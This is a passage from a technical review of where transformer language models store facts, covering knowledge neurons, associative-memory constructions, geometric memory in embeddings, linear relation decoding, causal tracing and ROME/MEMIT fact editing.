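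Some of these results follow partly from the method. Dai and colleagues adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, so the average of about four reflects that choice. They also chose neurons for their effect on the answer's probability, so we would expect silencing them to lower it. The editing test is better evidence that these neurons can influence the answer, although it failed about two times in three.

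The evidence that the neurons respond to the fact itself is also ambiguous. Dai and colleagues collected web sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, then hid the answer. The neurons were far more active on these than on sentences that mentioned only the subject and had a random word hidden. But a neuron that promotes "Dublin" wherever the context makes Dublin likely would show the same difference, even if the link from Ireland to Dublin were stored elsewhere in the network.

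Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They searched BERT for neurons that help it choose between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" before a noun. They found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones, in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Silencing the plural neuron made most singular words more probable and words such as "several", "both" and "scattered" less probable. "Scattered" can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals, so the neuron seems to reflect which words appear together as well as the grammatical rule.

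Silencing these neurons changed the model's choice between the singular and plural forms in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite an independent evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded for 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of facts, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge. They apply a similar criticism to ROME, a method that edits facts by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer.

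The grammar result shows that the method isn't specific to facts, but these layers could still store both grammar and facts. Geva and colleagues had already found wording and meaning side by side in their 2020 study. Niu and colleagues also set a high standard for knowledge. They expect a model edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome to agree that Rome is the capital of Canada. Unedited models can fail comparable tests too, as the reversal curse shows. The weak effects on the model's choices are stronger evidence against knowledge neurons, because if two to five neurons held a fact, silencing them should usually remove it.

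### An attempt to read a lookup neuron by neuron

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain how the weights of Pythia 2.8B, an open model from the same year, let it recall a complete set of facts. The facts were the sports played by 1,500 athletes, each from baseball, basketball or football. The team found five consecutive feed-forward layers that take the combined vectors of an athlete's name and produce a vector from which the sport can be read. On a filtered set of athletes, these five layers alone gave the right sport 86 per cent of the time.

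The five layers looked up facts without any attention between them, which supports the general claim that feed-forward layers do this. But the team couldn't break the lookup down into simple parts. They ruled out some of the simplest hypotheses about how the neurons do it, but judged that they had mostly failed at their original aim.

The failure may have to do with the task itself, and Google DeepMind's team considers in a later part of the series what kinds of explanation pure memorisation allows. A network that adds numbers has to compute intermediate results, such as a carried digit, and researchers can look for these. But nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so the activations between the name and the sport only have to differ enough from one athlete to the next for the last step to match each athlete to the right sport. They needn't represent anything a person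 would recognise. A full account of such a lookup might be no shorter than a list of the athletes and their sports.

### How a layer can hold more facts than it has neurons

A model that needed a separate neuron for each fact, as in the toy example, would also soon run out of neurons. A model with 32 layers of width 4,096 and the standard inner width has 524,288 neurons, while English Wikipedia alone has millions of articles.

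Associative-memory theory describes a more economical scheme. The outer product $v k^\top$ is a matrix that turns the key $k$, if it has length 1, into the value $v$, and turns every vector at right angles to $k$ into zero. To store many facts, one adds up one such matrix per fact:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top, \qquad W k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j .$$

The first term of the result is the right value, and the second is interference from all the other facts. Suppose the only two facts stored are Michael Jordan's sport and Michael Phelps's sport, and their keys have an inner product of 0.1. Looking up Jordan gives the value for basketball plus 0.1 times the value for swimming, so basketball still has the highest score.

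Storing more facts adds interference, but much of it cancels. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03, positive or negative. If all keys and values are random directions, a square matrix with 1,024 rows can store 10,000 facts, almost ten times as many as it has rows. The right answer then scores about 1. A wrong answer typically scores about 0.1 above or below zero, and even the highest of the 9,999 wrong answers scores only about 0.4. Every fact is spread over all of the matrix's roughly one million weights, so looking at one row at a time would reveal very little.

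The values can also carry probabilities instead of a single answer. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues that stores how often each token $u$ follows each token $v$:

$$W = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi(u \mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^\top,$$

where $w_E$ and $w_U$ are the embedding and unembedding vectors and $\pi(u \mid v)$ is the probability that $u$ comes next. Multiplying this matrix by the embedding of "San" gives a vector whose logits are approximately the log-probabilities of the tokens that follow "San", and the softmax turns them back into the probabilities.

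A purely linear memory, though, can't store anything about a pair of names that doesn't follow from what it stores about each name. If the key is the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan", the output is the sum of what the two names would retrieve separately. A feed-forward layer can store facts specific to the pair because its neurons apply a nonlinear function after the matching step.

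### Layers built to store facts

Some researchers calculate weights that make a feed-forward layer store a given list of facts, instead of searching trained models for this arrangement. They then count the parameters the layer needs. By their definition, a layer stores a fact if, given the fact's key, it produces a vector that has a higher inner product with the right value than with any other value.

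With $F$ keys and $V$ possible values, there are $V^F$ possible lists of facts, so any method needs at least $F \log_2 V$ bits to tell them apart. For 10,000 facts with 10,000 possible answers, the minimum is about 133,000 bits. If each parameter carries a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to $F \log V$.

The simplest constructions need far more than this minimum. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) assigns three neurons to each possible pair of a subject and an answer. Each neuron squares how well its key matches the input, so its activation is 4 if the key matches both the subject and the relation, and 1 if it matches only one of them. The layer can recover any one of subject, relation and answer from the other two, so it has no reversal curse. But 1,000 subjects and 1,000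 answers require three million neurons, or 300 per fact if there are ten relations.

Nichani and colleagues had published a layer in 2024 that needs far fewer parameters, in which the facts overlap. Its guaranteed capacity still fell short of the optimum by a factor that grows with the eleventh power of $\log F$, and the guarantee relied on keys and values being spread evenly in all directions, which they aren't in real models. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than theirs. It first maps each key to a short code, whose length grows only with $\log F$, and then expands the code into a vector that picks out the right value. This works because random projections can map many vectors into few dimensions and still keep them distinguishable.

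Dugan and colleagues also showed that how large a layer must be depends on how the value vectors are arranged, and that the best output for an answer isn't always the answer's own vector. Suppose the right answer's vector has length 1, and a wrong answer's vector points in the same direction but has length 2. If the layer outputs the right answer's vector, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one scores 2. If it outputs the opposite vector, the scores are $-1$ and $-2$, so the right answer scores higher. A measure of how easy the value vectors are to tell apart explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the required layer size, for both trained and constructed layers.

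Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, returned to sums of outer products. Their layer has the gated form of current models:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\, (A k_i \odot G k_i)^\top,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices $A$ and $G$ are filled with random numbers, and only $B$ depends on the facts. Multiplying two random projections has roughly the effect of squaring the overlap between keys, so an inner product of 0.1 causes interference of only about 0.01. For evenly spread keys and values, Garcia and colleagues proved that the right answer beats every other by at least

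$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}},$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ is the width and $C$ is a constant. This is positive if $md$, which is proportional to the number of parameters, grows as fast as $F \log F$. That matches the growth of the theoretical minimum, but only when one counts parameters. Counted in bits, the construction needs an extra logarithmic factor.

This layer may also help explain why the Google DeepMind team found so little in single neurons. The layer's keys are random, so no neuron matches anything meaningful, yet the layer as a whole returns the right answer for every fact.

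A construction can be much larger than a trained layer even if its parameter count grows at the same rate as the minimum. The best version by Garcia and colleagues, which fits the matrices to the facts instead of drawing them at random, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent on the same facts. The 2024 construction needs 10 to 104 times as many as that version. Trained layers evidently save parameters in ways that these formulas don't yet describe.

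### Swapping one layer for another

Recalling facts is harder for a layer inside a transformer than for one tested alone, because attention mixes a little of every other token into the key. Garcia and colleagues tested this by hiding a key among junk tokens in a prompt. The transformer became reliable only when the layer was wider than it had to be just to store the facts, so that the right answer scored clearly higher than the others. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off. Spacing the value vectors further apart let a layer hold more facts, but it also made the layer more sensitive to small changes in its input and harder for transformers to use.

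Garcia and colleagues then replaced the whole layer that held a transformer's facts. They trained a one-layer transformer on text about books and their authors, with the facts held in a frozen feed-forward layer. They then swapped in a second layer, in which some of the authors were changed, without further training. They gave the edit a single score based on whether the changed facts came out right, whether the others stayed the same, and whether the new answers survived rewording. With 10 per cent of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 out of 1, while AlphaEdit, the best of the existing editing methods they tried, scored 0.550. After the swap, the model was only about 2 per cent worse at predicting the rest of the text, as measured by perplexity. These layers came from gradient descent, but with constructed layers the score was still above 0.98.

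The constructions prove that a feed-forward layer can store an arbitrary list of facts while growing at close to the minimum rate, and that attention can learn to retrieve them, but not that trained language models use the same arrangement. Huang's neuron triples, Dugan's short codes and Garcia's outer products all return the right answers from quite different weights, so one can't tell from a trained layer's answers which of them it resembles. Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, one can rewrite any feed-forward layer as an associative memory of the examples it stores. Like the key–value formula, this result applies to every layer, so it doesn't show how training arranged the weights.

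Huang and colleagues found a small piece of evidence that constructed layers behave like trained ones. When they replaced their constructed layer with a pretrained one, the attention in front of it learned a similar pattern. This suggests that attention can use the two layers in the same way, though their inner workings could still differ.

The swap also depended on keeping the facts in one place. In the 2025 version of the experiment, described in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the feed-forward layer. They also had to freeze two of the attention matrices, because attention could otherwise have stored the facts. An ordinary language model has no such restrictions and many more layers. Swapping one of its feed-forward layers would remove everything else that layer does, and would leave in place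 any facts stored in the model's attention matrices or embeddings.

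## Facts held in the vectors that represent names

In a rival to the key–value account, the facts are stored in the vector for the name itself. The vector for "France" would already contain representations of Paris, the euro and the French language, added together, and the feed-forward layer would only select the one needed to continue the prompt. Researchers call this geometric memory, as opposed to associative memory, because the vectors' relative positions encode the facts.

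*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyzes an artificial task with $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different attribute, drawn at random from a shared pool of $N$. The model receives a subject and a relation, one token each, and must produce the attribute. Since the pairings are random, knowing some of the facts doesn't help guess the others.

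They proved that a one-layer transformer can answer all $NR$ questions with embeddings of width

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1 .$$

Each attribute has a code of $6 \log_2 N$ entries, all $1$ or $-1$. A subject's embedding consists of the codes of its $R$ attributes, one after another, followed by a zero. The embedding of relation $j$ has the number $j$ in the last place and zeros everywhere else. Attention adds the two vectors. The feed-forward part then gives each block $\ell$ of the sum a penalty $p = 2|j - \ell|$ and replaces every entry $c$ in the block with

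$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c - p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-c - p).$$

The penalty is zero for the block the question asks about, so that block's entries stay the same. The penalty is at least 2 for every other block, which turns their entries into zeros.

Suppose the codes had only three entries, and Anna's teacher had the code $(1, -1, 1)$ and her dentist $(-1, -1, 1)$. Anna's embedding would be $(1, -1, 1, -1, -1, 1, 0)$. Adding relation 2, "dentist", changes the final zero to 2. The first block then has a penalty of 2. Its first entry becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$, and its other two entries also become 0. The second block has no penalty, so the dentist's code comes out unchanged.

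With 1,024 people and four relations, $\log_2 N$ is 10, so the codes have 60 entries and the embeddings have 241. One can choose the codes so that the right answer scores 60 and no wrong answer scores more than 45. With about a million people ($2^{20}$), the embeddings need only 481 entries, about twice as many.

However, the model needs a separate vector for every person. The embedding table has about 247,000 numbers for the 1,024 people and 504 million for the million people, so it grows slightly faster than the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the model has about as many parameters in total as one that looks up facts in its feed-forward layer. Storing the facts in the embeddings instead of the weights that do the computing saves computation but not storage, because the program fetches only one row of the table per token, while an ordinary feed-forward layer uses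 all its weights every time.

Attention heads can also do the selecting. The same theorem gives a version with no feed-forward layer, in which each of $R$ heads copies out the block for one relation.

### What training finds

Gradient descent might still find a different arrangement, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. A width of 128 was enough to learn every fact in every case. For 16 relations, the theorem's construction would need a width of 1,153, so its constant is much larger than trained models need, and only its rate of growth could describe them.

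As a control, the researchers froze the input embeddings at random values, which forced the facts into the other weights. With 16 relations, these models needed a width of 512. That makes roughly 4.2 million trained numbers, counting the embeddings, feed-forward layer and unembedding, compared with roughly 1.2 million at width 128 with learned embeddings. The true gap may be smaller, since the researchers tested only a few widths.

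They then fixed the number of relations at eight and looked for the smallest width that gave 95 per cent accuracy as $N$ rose from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, each doubling of $N$ added about the same amount to the width, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, the width grew roughly in proportion to $N$ when the layer had 64 neurons, and to $\sqrt{N}$ when the number of neurons grew with the width. Both frozen-embedding results fit the explanation that the number of weights needed in the layer grows in proportion to the number of facts.

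The researchers also checked whether the learned embeddings contained the attributes. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subject vectors to attribute vectors and tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. The maps were almost always right in models with enough capacity, but no better than chance on frozen embeddings. Because subjects and attributes were paired at random, nothing about one subject could help predict another's attribute. The subject vectors must therefore contain the attributes, in a format that all subjects share.

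To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers changed a subject's vector just enough for one relation's map to return a different attribute. The model's answer about that relation changed accordingly, and its answers about the other relations mostly stayed the same. However, the researchers chose the version of the edit that worked best for each model size.

In the most direct test, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced all the facts at once. They randomly paired subjects with new attributes, froze the trained model, and used the linear maps to calculate a new embedding for each subject that encoded its new attributes. Without further training, the frozen feed-forward layer produced correct answers to a substantial share of the questions about the new facts. In models trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance. Garcia and colleagues had changed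 the facts by swapping the layer, while this test changed them by replacing the embeddings, so where these small models store facts depends on which parts the researchers train.

### Patterns that the training pairs don't state

Random pairings have no larger pattern to discover. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied facts that do connect. Their main example resembles an underground map with one central station and many lines that never meet again. The model learns only which stations are neighbours. If $\Phi(u)$ is the vector for station $u$, the simplest form of each kind of memory gives its neighbour $v$ a high logit in a different way:

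$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v).$$

The associative form uses arbitrary vectors and lists the pairs in the matrix $W$, while the geometric form has no list and has to encode the pairs in the positions of the vectors.

The researchers first trained models only on pairs of neighbouring stations. The vector for the last station on a line was closer to the vector for that line's first stop after the centre than to the vectors for other lines' first stops, even though the two stations had never appeared together in training. The researchers then trained models on the pairs and on naming the first stop for three quarters of the last stations. On some maps, with lines of up to ten stops, the models correctly named the first stop for all the remaining last stations. On the large maps, the training data had to include each pair in both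 directions to avoid the reversal curse.

These models could have used a lookup instead. On small maps, the same networks learned every pair even when their embeddings were frozen, leaving a single trainable layer to hold the list. Wide models learned the lookup in about two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. The geometric arrangement doesn't save much space either, since on such sparse maps a lookup is at most twice as complex. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why training still produces the geometric form. In a simpler network with only an embedding and an unembedding, they found that training favours directions that capture the large-scale shape of the map. The transformers' vectors were less orderly than this network's, and the researchers conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

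### Relations as linear maps

These experiments used artificial facts and small networks. For trained language models, the nearest evidence concerns how easily one can get from a name's vector to an attribute. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the vector $s$ at the last token of a subject such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and the final vector $o$ from which the model predicts "trumpet". They approximated everything in between by

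$$o \approx \beta W s + b,$$

with one matrix $W$ and one constant vector $b$ per relation. They didn't train the map. They calculated it from the model's own derivatives, which measure how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$, averaged over eight examples. These derivatives underestimate larger changes, and a factor $\beta$ above 1 corrects for this.

They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. For 48 per cent of the relations, the map predicted the same token as the full model for most subjects. It did much worse when applied to the subject's raw embedding, before the early layers had added to it. It also failed for some relations that the full model completed correctly. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. The map did worst on relations whose answers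 are names of people or companies.

The vector can contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice (for example, that the capital of England is Oslo) and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer 2 per cent of the time, while the linear map, applied to the subject's vector, ranked the true answer first 54 per cent of the time.

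The wide differences between relations also appear in newer models. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026). The linear map agreed with the model for 87.5 per cent of capitals but only 7.5 per cent of people's fathers. They also put each name in the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" and, without using any information about the relation, estimated which words the name's vector made the model likely to produce. Across 28 relations, the linear map tended to work better when this estimate ranked the model's answer higher (a correlation of 0.74, and 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models). So the maps seem to work best for attributes that are prominent in the subject's vector, such as a country's capital, and less well for attributes that few subjects are known for, such as a person's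 father.

The map may represent the relation mainly through the constant $b$. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and combined the constant from the map for capitals with the subject part, $\beta W s$, from the map for largest cities. This combination named 12 capitals correctly, as many as the full map for capitals did, while the constant alone named none. One explanation is that the constant raises the scores of all capitals and the subject part raises the scores of everything connected with the country, so only the right capital gets both increases. This way of selecting the answer would differ from Ravfogel's construction, which uses penalties.

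All these results depend on how the researchers measure linearity. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) measured linearity without derivatives and found that it varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation. Scoring only the first token of an answer can also mislead. In OLMo-3-7B, the predicted token for a person's university was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can score well without identifying any particular university.

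Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five language models, with 0.5 billion to about 14 billion parameters, to map the vector at a name to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first out of the whole vocabulary in 58 to 66 per cent of cases for people they had not been trained on, and in 33 to 46 per cent for films.

The researchers note that this evidence is only correlational. Real facts are also easier to guess than random pairings, since a first name like Giovanni suggests Italian. On a second set of facts, from Wikipedia, the probes correctly identified the language a person speaks about 85 per cent of the time, but the birthplace only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Comparing each probe with one given only the spelling of the name would show how much of this accuracy comes from guessing based on the name.

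### Lookup first, selection afterwards

Most names span several tokens, so the embedding table has no row for Michael Jordan that could store the fact that he played basketball. The table is also small, with about 6 per cent of the weights in the 32-layer model used as an example earlier, and most of its rows are for ordinary words and pieces of words. The early layers therefore have to build a vector for the person and get his sport from somewhere other than the embeddings of "Michael" and "Jordan".

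Google DeepMind's team found this for athletes, whose sport became readable after five feed-forward layers. In the probes on language models, too, attributes were easier to read in later layers than in the raw embeddings. For people, the average score rose from 0.44 at the embedding to 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where ranking the right token first scores 1 and ranking it second scores 0.5. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on written facts with one token per word, linear maps recovered 71 per cent of the attributes from the embeddings. In a similar experiment with one token for each whole name, linear maps recovered over 97 per cent.

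Both accounts can therefore be right about the same model, as Rohweder and colleagues argue. Early feed-forward layers would look up a person's attributes and write them into the vector, and later layers would select the one needed to answer the question. The vector would then hold the facts while the model is running, but the weights that store them would still be mostly in the feed-forward layers. The geometric account would be right about the form in which later layers receive the facts, but it would be right about storage only for names with their own token, such as "France".

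The accounts still differ on whether the later layers only select from the facts in a name's vector or also hold further facts, under keys that combine a subject with a relation. GPT-J may store the names of companies' chief executives in these later layers, or it may hold them in the company's vector in a form that a linear map can't read.

A version of the replacement test on a pretrained model would help to decide this. Researchers would edit the vector for a name after the early layers so that it encoded a combination of attributes that no real person has, then run the later layers unchanged. If the later layers returned each new attribute when prompted for it, they would be selecting attributes from the vector. If they returned the old attributes, or failed, they would depend on stored facts about the original person. Hernandez and colleagues came close to this test when they edited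 the vector for Miles Davis so that GPT-J output the guitar as his instrument. But they took the target from a real guitarist, Cat Stevens, so the edited vector might have matched a key for Stevens. They also counted an edit as successful if the new instrument came first, without requiring the answers about other relations to stay the same.

The errors of models too small to store all their facts are weaker evidence. In Ravfogel's one-layer models with learned embeddings, which were about 59 per cent accurate, 84 per cent of the wrong answers gave a different fact about the right subject, as if the model had named Anna's teacher instead of her dentist. With frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39 per cent. That is still about a hundred times the rate expected by chance, so these errors alone wouldn't show that a model has a geometric memory.

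## Whether a fact can be traced to one place and edited

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Where the model stores this fact can mean which activations the answer depends on while the model runs, which weights one could change to make it answer "Paris" instead, or which weights training changed when the model learned the fact. These places may differ. For example, weights in an early layer may produce the information about Seattle, a vector several layers later may carry it, and a change to yet another layer may override it. Researchers have methods for finding the activations and for changing the weights, but they disagree about what either method reveals about which weights training changed.

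### Tracing an answer through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to GPT-2 XL. The method compares three runs of the model.

In the clean run, the model gets the normal prompt, and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Space Needle", which hides the subject and usually makes the right answer less likely. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, such as the residual stream at the last token of "Needle" after layer 15, and let the later layers continue from there. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

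$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one vector raises it to 0.5. The indirect effect is then 0.4, half of the drop caused by the noise.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction from there. At the subject's last token, restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

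A vector can have a large effect just because it carries information to later layers, so Meng and colleagues also tested which layers' computations mattered. They restored a vector at the subject's last token but held the later feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such difference. The middle feed-forward layers therefore seem to turn a representation of the subject's name into something the model needs for the answer.

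However, the method can't isolate a single feed-forward layer. Each layer adds so little that researchers usually restore the outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together and call the centre of that block the "traced layer".

### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters $W_2$, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer (written $W$ below). They treat $W$ as an associative memory that maps a key to a value. The key is the whole pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, rather than the input that one neuron matches. The value is the layer's output.

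Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the keys and values already in the memory. The derivation assumes that $W$ fits these pairs with the smallest possible squared error, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The edited matrix $\hat W$ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while returning exactly the new value $v_*$ for the new key $k_*$:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_* .$$

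With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, the solution must satisfy $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, and assuming it is invertible,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*},$$

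where the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives the value of $\Lambda$. The change is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one.

The key determines when the edit takes effect. Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", so that it doesn't depend on the words before the name. They use gradient descent to find the value, which determines what the edit does. The search looks for a layer output that makes the rest of the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The numerator of $\Lambda$ is this value minus the layer's current output.

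The matrix $C$, the uncentred covariance of the keys, affects how much the edit disturbs other inputs. The researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction $k_*^\top C^{-1} k \,/\, k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*$ of the full change. Suppose there are two neurons and the new key $k_*$ is $(1, 1)$. Ordinary text activates the first neuron much more, so $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An existing key $(1, 0)$ then receives about 1 per cent of the change and $(0, 1)$ about 99 per cent. Without $C$, both would receive 50 per cent. ROME therefore changes the output less for inputs that are common in the sample and more for rare ones.

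To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns show how often the false answer became more probable than the true one. The last shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects, which the edit shouldn't affect.

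| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Rephrased prompt (%) | Similar subjects unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well on all three measures. The edits also affected the text the model generated freely. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

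ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can make about a hundred times as many edits as other methods and spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). If $K_*$ contains the new keys and $M$ the target values, the change to a layer, as given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), is

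$$\Delta = (M - WK_*)\,K_*^\top\,(C + K_*K_*^\top)^{-1} .$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the constraint as the main difference between ROME and MEMIT. ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. For a single fact with $s = k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, MEMIT's formula moves the output a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to its target, which is 80 per cent if $s = 4$.

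### From a successful edit to a storage place

Changing a fact by editing a layer that tracing points to does not prove that the layer stored the fact. Meng and colleagues had a further reason to think it did. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested, and they carried over to rephrased prompts best at layer 18.

The tracing step of this argument concerns activations. It applies to weights only because holding the feed-forward outputs fixed removed the effect. That result is an average over many facts and several layers, so it doesn't establish which layer produced the information about any particular fact.

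A successful edit shows that later layers will use an answer that arrives from the edited layer, but not that the old answer came from there. The formula makes $\hat W k_* = v_*$ true for any matrix $W$, including one that contains nothing about the Space Needle, and gradient descent chooses $v_*$ for its effect on the later layers. The method also isn't specific to feed-forward layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

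The argument also holds only if edits to other layers fail, or at least work less well the further they are from the traced layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one of these layers can't show which of them came to store the fact during training.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is easier to edit at the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each at nine layers. They measured an edit's success as the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of $-0.13$). At most other layers the correlation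 was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet these methods could still change them.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, where edits worked badly. That difference is probably why the choice of layer explained so much of the variation, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing effects and editing success when they scored rephrased prompts and similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or edited by fine-tuning.

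"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also reports attempts to make editing more like tracing by erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer even when noise hid the subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. The relationship was clearest in the noisy-subject task, which is the most similar to tracing and has the least practical use.

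Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where activations carry information, which is a separate question from where best to intervene. They credit it with pointing to the subject's last token, where edits do work better on average than at other tokens. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contributed, because every layer adds to the residual stream. They find this puzzling, since evidence they cite indicates that swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture on an earlier study that found the opposite, that layers can be reordered with little effect.

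In their seminar notes *Factual Association*, Kowshik and Feucht (2024) interpret the result as a criticism of the idea that individual weights hold facts. That interpretation goes further than the experiment supports, because even if a single layer stored the Space Needle's location, a strong enough signal from another layer could override it.

Later researchers have responded to the result in different ways. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) still traces facts but chooses which layers to edit by measuring how well the edits work. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses tracing to choose the layers, and its results are the best evidence here that tracing can help.

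Researchers edited mathematical and physical rules in four language models, for example changing the geometric mean from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. They expressed each of 200 rules as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance, such as the edited rule giving 5 for 16 and 9. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their strongest tracing effects in layers 2 to 4 and instances in layers 13 to 15. The three newer models showed a similar separation. Editing the two groups of layers separately scored an average of 50 percentage points higher than the best competing method on a measure of consistency across the three forms.

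However, the competing methods edited each form separately, so the comparison varies both where the edits go and how they are combined. Instances also require arithmetic, so their later peak may reflect the calculation rather than a second copy of the rule.

### Rephrased prompts and other kinds of model

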